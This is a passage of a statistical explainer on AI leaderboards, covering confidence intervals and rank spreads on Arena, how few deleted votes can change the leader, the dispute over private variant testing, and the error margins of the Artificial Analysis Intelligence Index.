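H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, and V measures how much individual votes differ in how they would shift the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, H and V are equal and the formula reduces to the textbook one. The sandwich version still works in large samples if the model is wrong, but its intervals are then for the best-fitting scores, which may describe some matchups badly.

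These were the top six entries in Arena's text leaderboard on 18 November 2026, with 95% intervals:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
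| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

The margins are close to what the vote counts alone would suggest. Between evenly matched models, one point changes the chance of winning by 0.144 percentage points. If a model's n votes are all against equally strong opponents whose scores are known, its 95% margin is

1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √n ÷ 0.00144 ≈ 680 ÷ √n points

That gives 10.4 points for Carbon and 4.7 for Argon. New models are the most likely to make news, but they have few votes and therefore wide intervals. The problem is worse in Arena's specialized categories. In one, the listed leader has 1,022 votes and a score of 1544 ± 19, and could hold any rank from 1 to 13.

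### What ten points are worth

In a direct contest where every voter picks a side, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the votes, or 514 out of a thousand. To find how many votes it takes before the 95% margin is as small as the lead itself, divide the margin for one vote by the lead and square the result:

(1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0144)² ≈ 4,600 votes

Even with that many votes, a true 10-point lead would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly twice as many votes. A 4-point lead, like Carbon's over Argon, would need about 29,000 direct votes just to equal the margin of error.

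Ties change these figures a little. The 51.4% on the main leaderboard counts each tie as half a win, so if a quarter of the votes are ties, the leader wins 51.9% of the rest. The 95% margin then shrinks to the size of the lead after about 3,500 votes, ties included.

Carbon had only 4,273 votes in all, so it and Argon have far fewer than 29,000 direct votes against each other. Most of the evidence about the gap between two leading models comes indirectly from their results against other models, which makes the error in the gap harder to calculate.

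### The error of a gap

The two scores in a comparison come from the same fit, so their errors may be related. The variance of the difference is

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

where the covariance measures how far the two errors move together.

Suppose two new models, A and B, have each been compared only with a third model, M. M's score relative to the reference has a standard error of 3 points, and A's and B's scores relative to M each have a standard error of 4 points. A and B then each have a standard error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points relative to the reference. An error in M's score shifts A's and B's scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them, which has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points. Treating A's and B's scores relative to the reference as independent would give √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points, which is too large because it ignores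 their covariance. That covariance is the shared variance, 3² = 9, and subtracting it twice gives √(50 − 18) = 5.7 points.

The covariance can also be negative. If two models, A and B, have been compared only with each other, and the scale fixes their average instead of a reference model, every point added to A's score is subtracted from B's. Treating the scores as independent would then understate the error of the gap by almost 30%. The choice of what to fix changes the error of each score and the covariance, but not the error of the gap.

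Arena's leaderboard shows an interval for each score but not the covariances between scores. Anyone can calculate these covariances for the past votes Arena has released, because LMArena has published its ranking software. For the current leaders, a reader has to assume that the scores are independent. Carbon's lead over Argon is then 4 points with a margin of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11, so either model could be ahead. Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 is 19 points with a margin of about 12, which is enough to show a difference.

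### Arena's rank spread

Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. The rank intervals for SWE-bench Verified came from thousands of simulated leaderboards, but Arena calculates its own directly from the ends of the confidence intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

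The best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse. If a leaderboard contained only Carbon, Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5, the results would be:

| Model | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1516 to 1536 | 1: no lower end is above 1536 | 2: Muse Wonder's upper end is above 1516 |
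| Muse Wonder | 1505 to 1517 | 1: no lower end is above 1517 | 3: both upper ends are above 1505 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1501 to 1513 | 2: Carbon's lower end is above 1513 | 3: both upper ends are above 1501 |

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule Carbon (1–2) and Opus 5.5 (2–3) are tied, even though their confidence intervals don't overlap. The same happens in the full leaderboard, where their spreads of 1–3 and 3–10 share third place. But Carbon can fall to third only if Muse Wonder's true score is near the top of its interval, and Opus 5.5 can rise to third only if that score is near the bottom, so the two can't both happen. Overlapping rank spreads are therefore weak evidence of a tie, and comparing the scores and intervals directly is better.

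### Overlapping intervals and a direct test

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but it requires a larger gap than a direct test of the difference, so it misses some real differences. If the scores are independent and have equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 2 × 1.96 = 3.9 standard errors of one score. A direct test at the 95% level needs a gap of only √2 × 1.96 = 2.8 standard errors. When two models are equally good, the direct test gives a false positive 5% of the time and the overlap rule about 0.6% of the time.

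Carbon and Muse Wonder appear to be such a case. Their intervals overlap between 1516 and 1517, and Muse Wonder's rank spread includes first place. But if the errors are independent, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so in a direct comparison, Carbon leads by between 3 and 27 points.

That test is fair for two models chosen in advance. But a leaderboard lets readers compare hundreds of models and notice the largest gaps, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance. Arena's 95% intervals are each calculated for a single model, so with 427 models, about 21 intervals would be expected to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that ranks formally require wider intervals, which would contain all the true scores at once in 95% of repetitions. They showed both kinds of interval in 2024.

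The strictness of the overlap rule partly offsets this. Among five equally good models with independent errors, the chance that the rule separates at least one pair is still below 5%, but among ten it is about one in seven. The rule is therefore too strict for a single planned comparison but too lenient for a search through a crowded leaderboard. The leader's score also tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, especially when a new model takes first place after only a few thousand votes.

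### Which voters and which prompts

The intervals estimate how much the scores would vary if the same kinds of people cast another set of votes on the same kinds of prompts. They also treat the votes as independent. But by January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, or almost three each on average, and one person's votes are probably correlated. That correlation would make the true error larger than the calculated one, as with related questions in a benchmark.

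Individual votes are noisy but not random. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, serving as experts, judge answers to 160 prompts. The original voters agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes but doesn't make the voters representative. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

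The mix of prompts matters at least as much. In another test, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations. A site whose users asked for more movie recommendations would have shown a smaller gap between the two models. On 22 November 2026, Carbon's lead over second place was 7 points overall but only 1 point on prompts about software and IT services, according to Arena.

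That mix can change, sometimes because of Arena's own decisions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and that the resulting votes have counted toward the leaderboards since May. The new prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena doesn't count comparisons in which users skip the choice, so none of the new votes are ties.

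The new votes also introduced two biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had produced the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms for both to the fit, similar to those for style. It expected scores to shift slightly as it added votes from the previous months. A model's score can therefore change even if the model doesn't, and the new score may fall outside the old interval.

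### When there is no single order

Bradley-Terry places all models on a single scale, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the models A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If every pair is compared equally often, each model wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. With enough votes, the confidence intervals would be very narrow, but Bradley-Terry would still predict an even split for every pair when the actual split is two to one.

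The early Arena data contain a possible but much weaker cycle of this kind. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. Each pair received between 351 and 869 votes, so chance could easily explain the cycle. Voters may still disagree systematically about which model is best, and a single score describes only their average preference.

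### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. They used 57,477 votes that Arena released, from a period when two versions of GPT-4 led the table. Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect separately and picked the votes that most favored the leader over a rival. They then deleted those votes and refitted all the scores. The refit confirms any change of leader they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

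Removing just two votes changed which model ranked first. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether GPT-4-0125-preview rose or fell, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so it must have moved from second place to first. One prompt asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, preferred GPT-4-0125-preview's answer both times. MIT News reported that Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

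Other rankings took more deletions, but usually still a small share of the votes:

| Ranking | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

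MT-Bench is a set of 80 carefully designed questions, and its judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think this explains its stability. MT-Bench also compared only six models, so there were fewer close rivals. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two.

Deleting the most damaging votes is very different from losing votes at random. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The leader stayed the same in 77 of them. In all the other rankings, the leader stayed the same every time.

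The random deletions also show how small the Chatbot Arena lead was. Deleting 1% of votes at random typically changes the gap between two models' scores by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader changed in 23% of trials, so the original lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. The two GPT-4 versions were practically level, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown that too.

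Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow several models to share first place. Deleting 29 of the 57,477 votes let another model join the group in first place. This result is harder to dismiss, although a few votes can move a model across any cutoff it lies close to. In WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone even by this stricter method, and ending its sole lead required deleting 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total.

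The small percentage of votes that must be deleted to erase a lead is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, deleting a small share of the votes can erase even a statistically significant lead. In a direct contest with 4,600 votes, a 10-point lead corresponds to about 2,366 wins to 2,234, and deleting 132 of the leader's wins, or 2.9% of the votes, would erase it. With a hundred times as many votes, a barely significant lead would disappear after deleting 0.3% of them. Second, most votes on a leaderboard involve neither of the two models being compared, so dividing by the total makes the share look smaller than it is.

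The effect of one vote on a model's score is roughly

174 × (result − expected result) ÷ (number of votes ÷ 4)

if its opponents are about equally strong. For Carbon, with 4,273 votes, one win at even odds is worth about 0.08 points. Deleting about 50 such wins would therefore erase its 4-point lead over Argon. That is over 1% of Carbon's votes but only 0.0005% of the 9.2 million on the leaderboard.

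Voters presumably misclick on answers from every model, so deleting only one model's unlucky losses also gives it an advantage instead of cleaning the data. Huang and colleagues recommend improving the votes, for example by asking people how confident they are or having mediators assess the answers. Neither MIT News nor The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports a response from Arena.

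## Private testing at Arena: choosing the best of several attempts

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1,417. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Testers soon discovered that the version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released, heise reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

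Arena responded with a statement, which Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, describing the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and adding that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison also recorded that Meta's announcement had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in half a sentence. Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). Many of the score differences were marginal, so a fall of 30 places may make the drop in points seem larger than it was. A confidence interval could not have revealed the problem, because the score of 1,417 may well have been accurate for a model that the public didn't have.

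### Counting the private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena's main site before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the site's image-understanding leaderboard. Google had 10 variants on the main site and Amazon had seven. A private variant is an unreleased model that collects votes under a code name. Its developer sees the score, can release whichever variant did best, and doesn't have to publish the other scores.

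To count them, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The count is approximate because fourteen models remained unidentified, some variants answered only once or twice, and several whose answers identified them as ChatGPT were Arena's own experiments. The 27 variants may also have been candidates for more than one Llama 4 model. Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' scores, so they couldn't calculate how much of Maverick's score of 1,417 was due to luck.

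Singh and colleagues also point to quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. They consider it unlikely that a company could respond this quickly without testing several variants at once. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

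Both sides of the dispute had a commercial interest. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.

### How much choosing can add

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best score. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the paper's summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, and these results are inconsistent. As explained in the section on SWE-bench Verified, the best of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. The variants' scores would therefore need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain, but only 27 to produce the second.

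Arena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. In its own simulation, which used real votes and identical models, the best of 50 variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

The two sides roughly agree on how much choosing the best of several identical variants raises a score. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, from which Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for the best of 50. Their approximation is too high for so few variants. The exact calculation gives about 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

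Real variants usually differ, however, and then choosing the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If S is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and E is the standard error of each measured score, the average gain from choosing the best of ten is

gain = 1.54 × √(S² + E²)

and the share of that gain that reflects real quality is

real share = S² ÷ (S² + E²)

if both follow bell curves. Suppose a developer tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores average 1,400:

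| | Variants are equal (S = 0) | Variants differ (S = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest measured score, on average | 1,410 | 1,432 |
| True score of the chosen variant, on average | 1,400 | 1,429 |
| Part of the gain due to luck | 10 | 3 |

If the variants are equal in quality, the whole gain is luck, and new votes should bring the score back toward 1,400. If they differ, 29 of the 32 points are real and will remain. The other 3 come from luck, which contributes less than it does among equal variants because quality more often decides which variant comes first.

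Singh and colleagues call the whole gain "bias" and stress that it doesn't disappear even with unlimited votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena replies that this confuses choosing a better model with sampling noise, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena is right that the part of the gain that remains with unlimited votes doesn't overstate the chosen model's score. In one example, Singh and colleagues put the "bias" at about 56 points for 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points. The exact figure is 47 points, of which only about 4 come from sampling noise.

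Unequal testing can still make a comparison between companies misleading. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants while the rival submitted only one. A customer who wants the model that Arena's voters prefer should still pick the higher-scoring one, if its lead is more than luck. But that lead doesn't show that the company generally builds better models.

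### How quickly the luck fades

Arena's strongest argument is that votes keep arriving after a model's release. The developer couldn't use these votes to choose the variant, so they aren't biased in its favor. If Arena simply combines them with the earlier votes, the remaining luck is

remaining luck = original luck × old votes ÷ (old votes + new votes)

How quickly the bias shrinks depends on how many votes a model gets, though Arena claimed that it "quickly goes to zero". In the example with ten equal variants, 2,000 new votes would reduce the 10 points of luck to 6, and it would take 27,000 to reduce them to 1. Gemini 4 Carbon, for comparison, was in first place with only 4,273 votes.

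Dropping all votes from before the release would remove this luck immediately, although the score would be less precise at first. Arena can filter votes by date. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, according to LMArena.

### An experiment with identical copies

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

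Arena answered, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference in performance. Each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, and if the errors were independent, the 17-point gap had a margin of about 30. At this precision, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues already knew that the models were identical, and the overlap doesn't refute their argument that a developer could publish the 1,069, keep the 1,052 private and move up four places without improving its model.

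They also compared two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each of which beat the other on some of Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of roughly 35 points, so the two versions probably differed in how much voters liked them. This supports both Arena's claim that private testing can identify a better variant and Singh and colleagues' claim that final candidates can differ enough for the choice to matter. But the experiment covered only one pair of versions from one company, so it can't show how large such differences usually are.

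### Votes as training data

Private testing also gives developers data, because they see the prompts that users send to their models. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. By contrast, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

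Arena disputed a related figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that the share for open models was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count 41 "fully open-source" models separately from the open-weight ones and report a share of 8.9% for them. The two groups together have 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 comparisons that Singh and colleagues sampled. Reka's most frequently shown model never appeared in more than 3.3% of a day's sample. These are the highest daily rates from small samples, so they probably exaggerate the usual gap. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Extra votes alone make a score more precise without raising it, but the extra data could help a developer improve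 its next model.

To estimate how much, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
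| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers. Human voters might have disagreed, so the experiment can't support a claim of a 112% gain on the Arena leaderboard. But it does suggest that training on Arena's prompts can improve answers to similar prompts without improving the model more generally.

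Arena argues that choosing a better variant is a real improvement. In its first public reply, which The Decoder quoted, Arena said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. The improvement is real for Arena's voters, but a variant that wins by suiting their tastes may be no better at other tasks.

Arena's ranking can also depend on which models remain in its comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models, retiring one while the mix of tasks changed altered the order of the other three. They made up the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirements could distort the ranking but doesn't measure how much they did.

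### Was the testing secret or unfair?

Singh and colleagues described an "unstated policy" that favored a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

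The evidence shows that companies used private testing very unequally, but not that Arena refused access to smaller developers. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could do so, which lends this suspicion some support.

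### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 included that statement. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at the same time, Arena would also mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A developer with 10 variants would have avoided the label, even though choosing the best of 10 equal variants adds about 10 points after 3,000 votes each. Arena also promised a public list of retired models.

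In September 2025 Arena introduced a broader "preliminary" label for any model it tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena no longer specifies how many that is.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026. Developers may still test several variants, within the limits of Arena's system, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three, but Arena has done neither.

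Arena has addressed the Maverick problem more directly. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version. For models that are already public, a developer can't stop a test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete.

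A private test now needs at least 1,000 votes, though Arena says most collect more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high on average, almost as much as Carbon's 19-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The "preliminary" label means that a score may change, but it doesn't include the number of variants the developer tested. Readers would need that number to estimate the likely size of the error.

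## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: averaging nine tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the scores don't depend on how each company tests its own model. On version 5.0.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The next few models are a point or two apart. Whether gaps that small reflect real differences between the models depends on the error in each test's score and the weight each test gets.

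### The nine tests

Artificial Analysis divides the weight equally between four categories:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office tasks within long business projects | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
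| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks on a command line | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
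| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions from many disciplines | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, one for accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and one for not guessing, with a weight of 5%. The second score is one minus the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, it said that 60% of the Index now came from tests with private questions or answers. This privacy makes memorization less likely than on SWE-bench Verified, but also makes paired comparisons on those tests harder for outsiders.

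### How AI judges rate office work

AA-Briefcase is the only one of the nine tests that produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, and the model has to hand in finished files. AI judges grade these files in two ways. In rubric checks, a judge decides whether one model's work meets a specific requirement. In pairwise comparisons, a judge picks the better of two models' work on the same task or declares a tie, with separate comparisons for quality of analysis and for presentation.

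Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each pairwise comparison from a panel of three: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It then fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges who make mistakes. In its standard form, the model is

P(judge prefers A's work) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A's work is better, and η (eta) is the probability that the judge recognizes the better work. The formula reduces to plain Bradley-Terry when η = 1, because the judge is never wrong, and the verdicts are no better than chance when η = ½. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgments, separately for each type of comparison.

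Suppose A wins 64% of its comparisons with B. Under plain Bradley-Terry, A leads by 100 Elo points. If the judges are right only 90% of the time, some of B's wins are mistakes, so A's win rate without judging errors would be 67.5% and its lead would be 127 points. When Artificial Analysis switched to Crowd-BT in September 2026, it reported that the ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same.

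Crowd-BT corrects for random mistakes but not for biases that the judges share. If all three overrate polished formatting, more comparisons will only measure that bias more precisely. The panel is meant to reduce judges' favoritism toward models from their own family. But the three judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any remaining favoritism would help those companies against rivals such as Meta, which has no model on the panel.

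Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches, and combines all three ratings into one. It then converts the combined rating into a score between 0 and 1:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000

AA-Briefcase anchors its Elo scale by giving GPT-5.5 at medium effort a fixed rating of 1,000, which converts to a score of 0.25. An extra 100 Elo points raise a model's AA-Briefcase score by 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and its Index score by 0.75 points.

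Each new model adds comparisons to the fit and can shift every model's rating. To keep the Index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model. An older model's Index score therefore does not reflect later comparisons, and measuring an old model against a new one relies on ratings from two different fits.

### The error of a weighted average

If the errors of the tests are independent, the standard error of their weighted average is

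standard error of the Index = √(w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂² + …)

where w is the weight of each test and SE is its standard error. The estimates below are not Artificial Analysis's own. They follow from its published weights and task counts under some simple assumptions. Every score is near 50%, where the standard error is largest, the tasks within each test are independent, and AA-Briefcase has no error at all. The standard error of a test with n tasks is then at most 50 ÷ √n points.

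| Test | Tasks | Standard error of the test | Times its weight | Share of the Index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 27% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 0.62 | 16% |
| All the others | | | 0.33 together | 5% |

The Index's total standard error is about 1.5 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The Index contains more than 5,000 tasks, but four tests with 308 tasks between them account for 95% of the variance. Adding thousands of factual questions to AA-Omniscience would barely change the standard error, but quadrupling the size of those four tests would reduce it to 0.8 points.

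Leaving out the error of AA-Briefcase makes little difference. If its rating were only as precise as 91 independent wins and losses against equally strong opponents, its standard error would be about 36 Elo points, or 0.27 points on the Index. Including it would raise the Index's total standard error from 1.53 to 1.55 points. AA-Briefcase's true error may be larger because the 91 tasks come from only four projects.

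For a gap between two models, the standard error also depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

standard error of the gap = √(2 × (1 − ρ)) × standard error of one score

The 95% margin for the gap is again about 3 points if the correlation is 0.5, and falls to 1.9 if it is 0.8. The correct margin for the leading models is probably in this range, but calculating it would require their task-by-task results.

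### What extra runs can fix

In five of the tests, Artificial Analysis runs each task three or five times, which reduces only the error from variation between runs. If a model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, its results don't vary between runs, so the standard error stays at 1.5 points.

Real models are less consistent. Suppose, as in Miller's example, that a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. With one run per task, the standard error would still be 1.5 points. The current numbers of runs would reduce it to 1.1, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 0.9.

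Under the same assumption, chance variation between runs contributes a standard error of about 0.7 points. If that variation is independent between models, the gap between two models has a margin of error of 1.9 points, even when the claim covers only these exact tasks. Running the Index again could therefore reverse the order of two models that are a point apart.

### The intervals that Artificial Analysis publishes

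Artificial Analysis gave Index scores without intervals in its October and November 2026 posts about the leading models. It does publish intervals for some other results. For example, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2's rating of 1,271 on AA-3D, a test of building interactive 3D scenes.

Running the same questions more times can narrow such an interval. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), a different index from Artificial Analysis, compares companies that host the same open models to see whether cheaper or faster service makes the answers worse. When Artificial Analysis increased the runs per question from 10 to 25 on a test with only 25 questions, the average 95% margin fell from 4.7 points to 2.6.

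These margins must describe variation between runs, because the choice of 25 questions alone could produce a margin of up to 20 points. Variation between runs is the right measure for testing whether two hosts serve the same model equally well on the same questions. But an Intelligence Index interval based only on this variation would be too narrow for a claim that one model would also do better than another on new tasks.

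### Who led in October and November 2026

Five announcements in about three weeks changed the top of the Index or set a new starting point:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Score | Closest model below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Version 5 starts with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place | 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 1 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 1 |
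| November | Claude Fable 5.2 takes first place | 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon, about 60 | about 5 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra takes second place | about 62 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | about 2 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon takes third place | 61 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | 1 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is approximate because Artificial Analysis reported only a gain of five points over GPT-6 Astra, which had about 57.

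Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) was well within the margin of error. Two equally good models would differ by at least a point about half the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 30% of the time at 0.8. Neon's lead over Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about one point over Neon were also well within the margin of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Carbon was about as large as the margin at a correlation of 0.8, and rounding could put it inside or outside that margin.

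Fable 5.2's lead of about five points over Carbon exceeds even the wider margin. Its lead of about three points over GPT-6.2 Astra is clear if the correlation is 0.8 and borderline if it is 0.5. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 as "Max, Default Fallback", so a weaker fallback model may have answered some of the questions. The score would then measure the service customers get, which may differ slightly from Fable 5.2's own ability.

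Most of Neon's one-point lead over Carbon seems to come from AA-Briefcase, which AI judges score. Carbon had a rating of 1,609 on that test when it joined the Index, and Artificial Analysis gave Neon 1,700. The 91-point Elo difference accounts for 0.68 points on the Index. GDP.pdf didn't contribute to the lead, because Neon scored slightly lower than Carbon on it at xhigh effort, the setting used for Neon's Index score of 61.

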